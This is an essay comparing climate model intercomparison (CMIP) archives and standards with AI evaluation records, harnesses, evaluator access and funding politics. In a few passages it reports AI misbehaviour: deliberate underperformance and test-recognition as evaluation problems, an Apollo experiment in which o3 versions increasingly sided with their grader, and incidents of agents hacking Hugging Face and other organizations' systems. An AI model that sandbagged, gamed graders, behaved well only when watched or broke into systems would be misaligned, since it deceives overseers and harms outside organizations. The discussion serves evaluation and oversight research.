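Like other CMIP benchmarking, the framework doesn't directly rank models, and reasonable statistics can disagree about which model is better. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a model's errors. Pattern correlation, written r, measures whether the model puts its high and low values in the right places. If m stands for the model's value at each of n places, o for the observed value, and a bar for an average over all the places, then:

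RMSE = √[Σ(m − o)² / n]

r = Σ(m − m̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²]

Take four regions of equal size and their rainfall in millimeters a day:

| | North | East | South | West | RMSE | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Model A | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 |

Model A has 3 millimeters too much rain everywhere, so its RMSE is 3, but it ranks the regions correctly and its correlation is 1. Model B is off by only 2 millimeters in each region, but its values for north and east are swapped, as are those for south and west, so its correlation is 12/√(20 × 20), or 0.6. Model B is better for estimating total rainfall, which it gets exactly right, and Model A is better for identifying the driest region. Because the files contain the rainfall itself, users can calculate whichever statistic they need, which they couldn't do if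 the centers had published only RMSE.

### What AI testers record

Three widely used AI harnesses save detailed results, but in three incompatible forms:

| Harness | Files | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | one log | task, model, software versions, settings, full transcripts and scores |
| HELM, from Stanford University | a folder with several files | settings, prompts, answers, statistics for each question and usually averages |
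| lm-eval-harness, from EleutherAI | a results file, and sample files if the tester turns them on | settings and averages; individual answers only in the sample files |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for such results and a public repository for them. Each record describes one run of one model. It has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what software and settings they used, and what each score means, including whether lower scores are better. An optional second file holds item-level results, with each question, its reference answer, and the model's response and score. For an AI agent, this file can include every tool call. Converters translate the logs of all three harnesses, and volunteers have added others for public leaderboards. A validator checks each submission. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so a correction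 becomes a new record linked to the old one.

By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with about 230,000 results from 31 formats. It grew this large partly because it accepts incomplete records. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of entries include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In 98% of all results, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown. CMIP, by contrast, required complete labels. It could do so because the centers were producing new files for the purpose, whereas almost no old AI results would meet that requirement.

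AI evaluation also lacks an established counterpart to the CF names. For example, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, can be calculated per token (a word or part of a word) or per word, and papers often don't say which. Batzner and colleagues show that the same predictions by Llama 2 7B give a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word. Model names vary too. The repository's list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604.

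Converting old logs can add errors. If an answer in an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score, the converter gives it a zero and marks it wrong. A netCDF file uses a special value for missing data, which distinguishes a gap from a measurement of zero.

A separate project, OpenEval, focuses on item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes its archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to 160,000 test questions. The archive stores both the original question and the version the model received, so researchers can tell a hard question from a badly worded prompt. Researchers can also use such data to find questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones, which may indicate a wrong answer key. However, one response from every model to every question would make 71 million, so the archive lacks at least 85% of the combinations,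 and the number of models tested on a dataset ranges from 11 to 252. CMIP has fewer gaps of this kind because every participant has to run the DECK.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a website they built that combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags missing information. They applied it to about 102,000 results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For AI agents, the plan and limits of the run were always missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers could not check them against anyone else's. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

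On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 17% for the outsiders' entries. This may understate how much developers disclose, since a system card can describe in prose what a database entry leaves out. Some models also don't let users set the temperature, so there is no temperature setting to report. But software can't compare settings that are scattered through system cards, and CMIP's labels exist to solve that problem.

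### The same test in two harnesses

These missing settings can change scores substantially. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests. In the best-known case, from 2023, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in HELM and 48.8% in lm-eval-harness. HELM scored the letter the model wrote, while lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer.

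More recent cases show that the problem persists:

- According to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another. The questions were the same, and all 26 configurations tried were ones that people use.
- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.
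- The developers of a new language model rescored several rivals with their own code and compared the results with the published figures. In *dQwen3.5* (2026) they report a median difference of about 2 points over 18 comparisons, but about 13 points on two coding tests.
- *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a bias test in lm-eval-harness whose code assumed a fixed list of "unknown" answers. On a dataset with different answers, it silently misclassified more than 8,000 responses.

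Other studies find much smaller effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents organize scattered information, found that changing the harness raised or lowered the average score by less than a point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three commercial-grade coding harnesses and found that switching between them changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. None led consistently across seven models.

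The two sets of findings are compatible. Many of the large gaps come from how a harness words the question or extracts the answer, and the studies with small effects compared mature tools for agents. But even a small effect can change which of two similar models scores higher. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the choice of model moved scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of harness. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which were almost 40 points apart, so the harnesses must have differed by at least 7 points. That hardly matters when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could easily matter when comparing leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only 5 points apart.

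Item-level records help to explain such gaps because they can reveal problems that can't be discovered from averages. Batzner and colleagues found such problems when they reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models and compared the answers with HELM's official ones. On one benchmark, the question numbers matched but none of the 1,000 questions did, because a software update had changed the order of the rows in a table and the same random seed had picked different questions. On another, the official record for Pythia contained only blank answers, all scored zero, because the model had begun each answer with a new line, which the harness took as the signal to stop.

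### A CMIP record beside an AI record

Every Eval Ever has fields for most of what a CMIP file records, but not all:

| | CMIP file | Every Eval Ever record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | name from a controlled list | developer and model name, with variant spellings |
| Test | experiment name from a controlled list | benchmark name and data source |
| Run | a label such as r1i1p1f1 | a random identifier |
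| Conditions | set of forcings | temperature, prompt, tools and limits, if known |
| Quantity | CF standard name and unit | metric, its range and whether lower is better |
| Position | latitude, longitude, height and time | **no counterpart** |
| Origin | the earlier run that this one branched from, and when | **no counterpart** |
| Tester | the center itself | developer, outsider or contributor |
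| Correct answer | **no counterpart** (observations have their own files) | reference answer |
| Score | **no counterpart** | score and, sometimes, its uncertainty |
| Resources used | **no counterpart** | tokens and time, if known |

AI testers could fill one of these gaps fairly easily by adding a field that shows which earlier model a developer started from. This would help researchers judge whether two models are independent.

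The lack of positions for test questions is harder to fix. If two climate models use different grids, a researcher can estimate the temperature at a point between two grid cells. Testers can't estimate an AI model's answer to a question "between" two others, so they have to give every model the same questions or find another way to put the results on a common scale.

The most important difference is that AI evaluation records include a score and CMIP files don't. A CMIP file contains a simulated climate, which researchers can score in ways nobody had thought of when the center ran the model. An AI record allows this only if it includes the model's responses, which are optional in Every Eval Ever.

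### Who submits the results

In CMIP the modeling centers prepare and publish their own files, whereas Every Eval Ever relies mostly on people outside the AI developers to collect results that are already public. About 71% of its results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and leaderboards. Batzner and colleagues list 27 source organizations, including Google DeepMind with 108 results (0.05% of the total) but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies' models are among the most frequently tested, but almost all of the results for them come from other organizations.

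Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that reporting practices shift once a community sets a new standard. CMIP could also enforce its standard, because a center that ignored the format could not take part. Every Eval Ever will accept a developer's results from a leaderboard whether or not the developer cooperates, so it has little to withhold from developers who ignore its format.

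A company that logs its tests in Inspect could convert them with existing tools, so the software is probably not what stops developers. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because the item-level format requires the text of each question. Publishing that text could spoil a test for future models and, if the test is about making pathogens, could be dangerous. Developers could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the question that is almost certain to change if the question does. The format already has an optional field for one. Outsiders could then check, without seeing the questions, that two developers had used the same ones, but they would still have to trust the developers' scores.

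## Comparing models from their outputs alone

A modeling center that takes part in CMIP has to publish its simulation output and a short description of its model, but it can keep the source code private, and many centers do. AI developers might find this the most attractive part of the precedent, because the trained model is their product.

### Closed code in an open archive

For *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models* (2025), García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel tried to get the code of every model in the first six phases of CMIP. They looked for download links, then emailed and telephoned. They obtained the code of 18 of the 121 coupled models: one from CMIP3, ten from CMIP5 and seven from CMIP6, including the American models E3SM and CESM. Nobody had preserved the code from the first two phases. The centers that refused did not answer a survey about their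 reasons. Some may face legal restrictions, and others may have inherited code they have no right to share, but these explanations are guesses. García-Rodríguez and colleagues know of no evidence that CMIP's results are invalid, but they warn that closed code makes it easier to cast doubt on them.

The output is much less restricted. CMIP6 centers released it under Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse it, usually as long as they credit the center.

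For CMIP7, a center must also fill in the Essential Model Documentation (EMD), and CMIP won't register a model or publish its output without it. Version 1.0 requires the model's name, family, release year and calendar, the components it simulates (such as the ocean or sea ice) and at least one published reference. The center also describes each component's grid. Without that description, researchers couldn't tell the model's real resolution from output published on a standard grid. The documentation also lets them see whether two models share an ocean component.

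*Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7* (Hassell and Levavasseur, 2024) describes a form on which the modeling center either links to each component's source code or enters "private". In March, CMIP's *model component* (2026) register listed ten components. Five had code marked private, including the atmosphere and sea ice components of a French model, and only two had links. The form has no field for how the center tuned the model.

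### What the files can and cannot show

Outsiders can find out how a model behaves without its code. They can measure its errors by comparing its output with observations, and its response to a forcing by subtracting the control run from the forced run. They can also find failures shared across the field, such as the mismatch in the tropical Pacific. Dunne and colleagues report that observed trends in Southern Ocean surface temperature are also at or beyond the edge of what CMIP6 models simulate.

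Explaining an error from outputs alone is harder than finding it. Only one CMIP6 model, GFDL-ESM4, explicitly represented the microbes that break down carbon in soil, and its soil carbon was among the least accurate. Its microbe formulas may be bad, or they may be an improvement that exposed a mistake elsewhere, which simpler models happen to hide. Dunne and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the surest test would be to rerun the model with the microbes switched off, which requires access to the model itself.

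A right answer can also mislead if two errors cancel. Suppose that clouds cover 60% of a region and reflect 50% of the sunlight that hits them, so they reflect 30% of the region's sunlight. A model with 50% cloud cover and 60% reflection gives the same 30%. If warming then clears the clouds from 5% of the region, the share reflected falls to 27.5% in reality but to 27% in the model, so the model exaggerates the change. Checking the reflected sunlight alone would not reveal the original errors, but checking the cloud cover would, if the center also published it.

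CMIP requests cloud cover and about 2,000 other variables, many at several heights or depths, so its "output" includes a good deal of what happens inside the model. AI testers usually see only a chatbot's replies, which is like having a climate file that contains only the surface temperature. But anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it a new question, while someone who downloads CMIP files can't run a new experiment.

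### What AI evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read replies. They may also get the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, a partial view of its internal activity, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets evaluators see and change everything inside the model. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

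Information about a model is separate from access to it. A developer could reveal what was in the training data but allow only black-box access, or the reverse. Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access, information and time into three access levels. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in ability when the release depends on the evaluation's result. They consider the middle level "clearly within reach" for developers today.

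How much access an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another on a set of tasks | an interface | the replies are enough to calculate the scores |
| A model can do something dangerous | an interface, preferably to a version that doesn't refuse | one clear success settles it |
| A model probably can't do it | the chain of thought, fine-tuning and several weeks | a failure may be a refusal, a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance |
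| A model behaves well only because it recognizes a test | the chain of thought and internal activity | the replies may look the same either way |
| Training produced a bad tendency, or hid one | earlier versions, training data and the developer's records | the finished model may show no trace of it |

The fourth row gives Apollo Research's (2026) main argument for white-box access. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help, but it may leave out what drove the model's behavior.

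An experiment by Apollo illustrates the last row. Apollo took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader and its developer wanted different things. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late version 87%, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Testing only the late version would have shown that it favored the grader, but not that this tendency had grown during training.

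Time is often the scarcest kind of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, evaluators have little chance to fix a failed test or design a new one, so extra access to the model may not help them much.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

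Climate scientists rarely need to worry that a center changed its model after submitting results, because the archived simulation is what people use. But an AI evaluation is useful mainly as evidence about the model that people will get. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model significantly during a 20-day evaluation. The developer can also change the instructions, filters and tools around the model, before or after release.

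An evaluator can repeat part of the test on the public version, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of 1,000 questions before release, and the evaluator gives the public version another 1,000 from the same pool. Even if nothing has changed, the two scores will typically differ by about 2 points by chance. A real drop of 2 points would be easy to miss, and so would a change that affects only a few dangerous requests.

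A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator can't look into, offers a stronger check. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach that Google published in August 2026 with several partners, including AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run. Google then supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI supplied encrypted test prompts, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The hardware produced a signed report of the code it was running, so neither side could secretly substitute different code. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, had argued for protecting both sides' secrets in this way.

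The pilot still required trust in Google. MINT Research reports that AVERI accepted some proprietary code it could not inspect, and that Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's report. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Extending the method to the largest models will take more engineering, although the partners found that legal agreements and code review cost more than the computing.

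The hardware's report also covers only the machine that ran the test. A developer could link the test to the public service by publishing a hash of the tested weights and letting an outsider check it against the weights on the servers that customers use. A match would still leave the instructions and filters around the model unchecked.

### Outputs that rivals could train on

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Climate scientists openly do something similar when they fit fast statistical models, called emulators, to the output of full climate models. The centers that built the climate models lose nothing from this, but an AI developer could lose customers to a rival that distilled its model.

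Publishing ordinary answers probably adds little to this risk, because a rival could collect as many as OpenEval's archive holds, about 24,000 per model, by paying for access. Chains of thought are more sensitive because they show how a model reached its answers, and customers often get only a summary. Grey-box data adds a further risk because a rival can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design.

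Apollo has proposed assessments of training runs in which evaluators would read chains of thought in bulk on machines the developer controls, with limits on how much data can leave. A restricted archive for shared evaluations could work the same way, but the developer would then influence who can check its results, whereas anyone can check CMIP's. A developer could instead publish everything under a license that forbids training on it, but a violation would be hard to prove without seeing a rival's training data.

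Publishing only scores would avoid most of the problem, but readers could no longer check whether a test had worked. HELM's record for Pythia contains blank answers, which would have looked like an ordinary failure by the model if HELM had published only the score.

A sensible compromise would be to publish final answers to harmless questions and keep the chains of thought in the restricted archive. The published answers would be enough to check most scores but not to explain them.

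### Answers too dangerous to publish

If a model gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, the transcript is strong evidence of what it can do, but nobody should put it in an open archive. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing hazardous details that aren't essential to the result, restricting the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security, and using nondisclosure agreements. However, readers may need the hazardous details to judge whether the answer was correct. Nondisclosure agreements can also cover findings that are embarrassing but not hazardous.

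Without a transcript, a low score on a test about pathogens could mean that the model lacked the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the grader made a mistake. A government assessing the risk would want to know which, because a model that refused may answer once somebody finds a way around its safeguards.

The public sometimes gets less than a score. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results. In the enclave pilot, AVERI sent Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot showed a way to keep information secret during a test, but it gave outsiders no result to compare with another model's.

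It would help if two or more independent groups graded the same restricted transcripts and published their scores, grading rules, the share of refusals and how often they disagreed. Readers would still have to trust the graders, but a mistake by one group would be more likely to be found. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, makes a related request, asking companies to admit several evaluation organizations, give them full editorial control, and let them disclose their disagreements and the access they had.

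### Access and evidence

In September 2026 several developers called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports embedding evaluators by citing a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose early in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that this access produces useful results.

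CMIP gives some support to the claim in Brookings' title. Its users have no special access to the modeling centers, and most can't get the models' code. They still produce evidence because the experiments have controls, the files are labeled, and outsiders can repeat the analysis.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was the reverse case, because the investigators had access but no evidence on an important question. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training. Their work therefore could not confirm or refute OpenAI's account that a training run had reinforced complex cheating.

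But CMIP doesn't show that outputs are enough for AI. Its users mostly ask how models behave, and when they ask why, they have thousands of variables to work with. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified the recent incidents in which AI models broke into other organizations' systems. A public archive of test answers would not have changed that. Investigating such incidents requires access to more than outputs, though that access isn't sufficient on its own.

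Outside access is also still limited. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

The climate precedent suggests an easy first step, requiring a form like the EMD for every published evaluation. The form would record the version tested, the safeguards and tools in place, the evaluator's access and time, and any questions the agreement ruled out. A developer could still write "private" in a field, as a modeling center can, but readers would at least know what was missing.

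## The shared archive, who pays for it and its exposure to politics

CMIP's archive is spread across the data centers of the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), which are mostly at large national facilities. The centers run compatible software so that researchers can search all their holdings at once. Each country pays for its own part, so the archive doesn't depend on any one government, but any contributing government can withdraw its funding.

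### From a modeling center to a user's computer

One center could hold all of CMIP3's output. Output grew to about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) in CMIP5, and this growth made a federation of centers necessary, according to *Coordinating an operational data distribution network for CMIP6 data* by Denvil, Ames and colleagues. They planned for about 20 petabytes from CMIP6.

Some sites run only a data node, which stores files and sends them to users. Others also run an index node, which holds a searchable catalog of the files on all the data nodes. CMIP has listed six search sites for the federation, two in the United States and one each in Germany, Britain, France and Australia.

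The near-surface temperature file from CM4, the Princeton model, shows how the parts fit together. In CMIP6 such a file went through six steps:

1. Checking. A program called PrePARE compared the file's name, labels and time period with CMIP's rules. Files that failed could not enter the archive.
2. Versioning. The dataset received a version number made from a date, such as v20180701.
3. Identification. Each file carried a persistent identifier, a unique code that a lookup service can trace to the file's versions and copies even if the file moves.
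4. Publication. The data node sent a description of the file to an index node. The index nodes copied new entries from one another, so within a few minutes a search gave the same results everywhere.
5. Replication. Other data centers copied the file for their own users and published their copies as replicas. There were typically two or three copies of the data.
6. Download. A user filtered the catalog by model, experiment and variable, and the index pointed to a node that had the file. The catalog also gave a checksum (a hash of the file), which the user could recompute to make sure that the download was intact.

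Most centers keep only the part of CMIP6 that their users want, because copying data between centers is slow. Denvil and colleagues report that a well-configured connection between two centers could move about 25 terabytes a day in tests. Copying 20 petabytes at that speed would take 800 days, and centers found the speed hard to sustain in practice. Most will also keep only part of CMIP7, and CMIP advises modeling centers to keep their own backups. It also requires them to structure each file so that users can read the part they need over the internet without downloading the rest.

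Errors turn up after publication too. A center that finds one describes it in a public errata service and then retracts the dataset, along with any replicas. It publishes the corrected data under a new version number. Anyone with an old file can look up its identifier to see whether a newer version exists and why. In CMIP7, users can also report problems, and moderators pass the reports on to the center.

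Some institutions download large parts of the archive and never publish their copies as replicas, so the federation can't keep those copies up to date. A researcher who uses one may be working with data that the modeling center retracted long ago.

The archive's sites held five rehearsals in the first half of 2018, before CMIP6 opened, starting with about 10 gigabytes of test data and reaching 1.5 terabytes by the fourth. In the first rehearsal, some files failed the check because the formatting and checking software used inconsistent lists of terms. The sites did not practice retracting and replacing a dataset until the fourth.

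### Six years to replace the software

ESGF describes the original design as a network of equal nodes that can join or leave without disturbing the others. A conventional server is a single point of failure. But if only one node in the network holds a file, users can't get it while that node is down. The software was also difficult to install. Installation at first involved a mixture of scripts and manual steps, and the developers had to keep releasing new versions as the programs the software relied on changed.

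Engineers began to rebuild the system in 2020. By May 2025 the old catalog was in such poor condition that ESGF (2025) announced a "short period" during which a search would cover only the American nodes or only the European and Australian ones. Some datasets appeared in just one set, so researchers who couldn't find something had to search again in the other. CMIP also told groups publishing through the Livermore laboratory's index to start changing how they did so.

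CMIP first hoped to have the new system by August 2025, and later planned to launch it in May 2026. On June 4, 2026, CMIP (2026) announced that it was ready to publish CMIP7 data. The period that was meant to be short had lasted a year. According to CLIVAR, an international program on the ocean and climate, the deadline for papers meant to inform the next IPCC report is March 15, 2027, a little over nine months after the announcement.

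The new system has two catalogs, one in the United States and one in Europe, both on commercial cloud services. OSGeo's *ESGF Next Generation* explains that each update passes through a shared stream of messages, so a catalog that has been offline can catch up. The files stay spread across the data nodes. ESGF2-US (2025), the American branch of the federation, shows the US Department of Energy and Britain's Centre for Environmental Data Analysis (CEDA) as the two catalog hosts. The new system should be more reliable than the old one, but its search service depends on two institutions instead of six.

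The delay has several possible causes, probably including money. Kershaw (2022), in *ESGF, a Globally Distributed Software Infrastructure*, describes the federation as a collaboration sustained by research institutions. Each has to find its own funds. In Europe, much of the work depended on a series of EU projects called IS-ENES, the third of which ended in 2023. In the United States, the Oak Ridge, Livermore and Argonne national laboratories share the work, and *Hosting downscaled decision-relevant community data products in ESGF2-US* (2026) names a data management program within the Department of Energy's Office of Science as the sponsor. Dunne and colleagues describe a related problem in CMIP itself, where the modeling centers bear most of the cost while the people who analyze the output get the credit in the scientific literature. They also write that the infrastructure for running climate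 models as a continuous service does not yet exist at any center, or at the national or international level.

Open access makes the funding problem worse. *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026) reports that American groups contributed about 1 petabyte to CMIP6 and got access to about 15, but a country that contributed nothing could download the same 15 petabytes. Contributors also get scrutiny of their own models and some influence over the standards. Those that host a large node get fast access to the data too, which matters more as the archive grows. These benefits are harder to defend in a budget negotiation than access available only to countries that pay.

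### What the United States proposed and did

Four American groups usually take part in CMIP, and by March 2026 all of them faced cuts or uncertainty.

The most direct threat was to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado. The National Science Foundation funds NCAR, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a consortium of 129 universities, manages it. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the administration would break NCAR up. AIP's *The Week of Dec 22, 2025* (2025) quotes Vought calling NCAR "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country".

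*Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes internal emails that later came out in court. Budget office staff proposed "taking action against" climate research at the Climate and Global Dynamics Lab and moving NCAR's supercomputer to the University of Wyoming, where its work would shift away from climate. The staff had trouble separating climate research from weather research. One listed the atmospheric chemistry program as worth keeping because it helps with weather and wildfire research, while another listed it as a target because it informs rules on emissions.

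In January 2026, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* invited ideas for restructuring the center, due by March 13. But on February 12 an NSF official told UCAR that the agency had already decided to transfer the supercomputer. UCAR sued in March, and on June 1 a federal judge blocked the transfer while the case continues. *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the judge found NSF had given no explanation and had not waited for the comments it asked for. The president had also been pressing Colorado's governor to free an elections clerk convicted of tampering with voting machines, and the judge thought the decision might have come from the administration's dispute with the state. If so, a climate model lost staff partly because of a dispute unrelated to climate.

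By the time of the ruling, eight people who worked on the supercomputer and 16 from other parts of UCAR had left, and the organization was struggling to replace them. Equipment had been offered for sale and several important projects were on hold (Waldman, 2026, *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*). In August the Environmental Defense Fund filed a federal lawsuit over the plan, the second by Heltzell's count (2026, *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*). The group argues that the administration has no authority to close the center (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*).

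NCAR is still open. On October 21, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU* (Merket, 2026) described UCAR as its manager. In January 2027 NCAR is due to host a workshop analyzing the first CMIP7 results in the Mesa Laboratory, which Vought intended to close. In March NCAR told Harvey that it was operating as normal, although it was unclear how moving the supercomputer would affect its CMIP runs. The injunction has so far prevented the move, but the court has not made a final decision.

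The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, which built CM4, belongs to the research division of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The White House's proposed 2026 budget would have eliminated that division, which received $638 million in 2024, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Congress passed its own spending bill in January 2026. John Dunne, who works at the laboratory and co-chairs the panel that runs CMIP, told Harvey in March that the laboratory would carry on with the work Congress had funded. But more than 2,000 people left NOAA during 2025, including some who would have helped with the CMIP7 simulations. The German broadcaster DW reports a further proposal to cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's next budget.

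NASA confirmed that its scientists would take part in CMIP7. But in February the White House withheld money Congress had approved for the agency's science missions, and it was unclear how this would affect the climate modeling group.

The Department of Energy matters to CMIP because it has its own climate model, E3SM, and pays for PCMDI, the Livermore program that helps maintain CMIP's standards. It also pays for the American part of ESGF, one of the few places in the world that hold a large pool of CMIP data. *From the Program Manager, November ’25* (Geernaert 2025) told the E3SM team that the model was still a high priority for the department, but also reported staff cuts and a stopgap budget that ran only to the end of January. Four months later Harvey could not establish whether the department would contribute simulations to CMIP7, help set its standards or store its data.

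Some of that work continued. PCMDI updated CMOR, the program that most centers use to format their output, for CMIP7, and the American catalog was ready in June along with the European one. Paul Durack, a leading figure in CMIP, had meanwhile left Livermore for a government job in Western Australia. The administration then proposed a cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2027. *AGU joins Energy Sciences Coalition letter rejecting cuts to the Department Energy* (Bergstrom, 2026) reports that scientific societies asked Congress to reject the cut and provide $9.5 billion instead.

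The United States also pulled back from the IPCC. In February 2025 the administration kept federal scientists from attending an IPCC meeting in China, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. The withdrawal did not remove American centers from CMIP, and Dunne got the administration's approval to attend CMIP's workshop in Kyoto that March.

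The proposals to abolish institutions have mostly failed or stalled because Congress kept funding the institutions and a court intervened. The loss of people has been harder to prevent. In Dunne's worst case, CMIP7 turns out no better than CMIP6. It will be hard to tell how close CMIP7 came to that outcome until the centers have published most of their simulations.

### Who took up the work

Harvey reports that CMIP will continue with or without the United States, and some of its essential functions are already duplicated elsewhere. If the American catalog closed, users could still search the archive through CEDA's. Engineers started the redesign in 2020, well before the cuts, so the duplication looks more like sound engineering than a political precaution.

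Work on the software is also spreading to more institutions. CMIP has replaced Livermore's PrePARE with a checker that the ESGF community develops in public. Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science maintains the new tool that arranges files for remote reading. CMIP's project office is in Britain, and the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) hosts the office of the wider research project to which CMIP belongs. DKRZ reports that participants at the Kyoto workshop discussed moving CMIP's infrastructure to a "sustained operational mode", though this doesn't mean that funding has been committed.

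Storage and computing are harder to replace. Durack told Harvey that no other country has as much computing power as the United States. If the Department of Energy stopped holding a large pool of CMIP7 data, foreign centers could still serve their own files, but they would have to handle more traffic and store more replicas. Money is short even for small events. The January workshop has sites in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo. CMIP's project office and a private group, Spark Climate Solutions, are paying for some of the travel to Boulder, but the organizers were still looking for money for the other two sites.

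Replicas also protect only results that already exist. If an American center stopped running its model, no foreign data center could produce the missing simulations.

### How public AI testers have fared

A public archive of AI evaluations would face similar pressures. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, and both institutes changed their names and priorities within two years of their founding.

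Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force with £100 million in initial funding. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget remained large, at about £66 million a year.

The American institute was always smaller. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept the job of making voluntary testing agreements with developers, but the department also asked it to assess foreign adversaries' AI and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

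Neither government closed its institute, and both still wanted tests for the most dangerous abilities. Public funding therefore looks less fragile than the American climate record alone suggests. Their mandates did change, though, and comparing models over many years requires tests that stay the same, as most of the DECK has. If the British institute had started a series of comparable bias tests in 2023, it would probably have had to stop after little more than a year. The American center's new role also makes it a doubtful host for results from Chinese developers, who might reasonably wonder whether it could treat them as neutrally as their American rivals.

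### Choosing a host for an AI archive

There is so much climate data that few institutions can store all of it. AI results take up much less space. Suppose 50 models attempt 10,000 tasks five times each, and each record, including everything an AI agent did, is one megabyte. The total is 2.5 terabytes, or one eight-thousandth of the 20 petabytes that CMIP6 planned for. At the speed ESGF's sites reached in tests, another center could copy the whole archive in under three hours. Even if the records were 100 times larger, copying them would take ten days.

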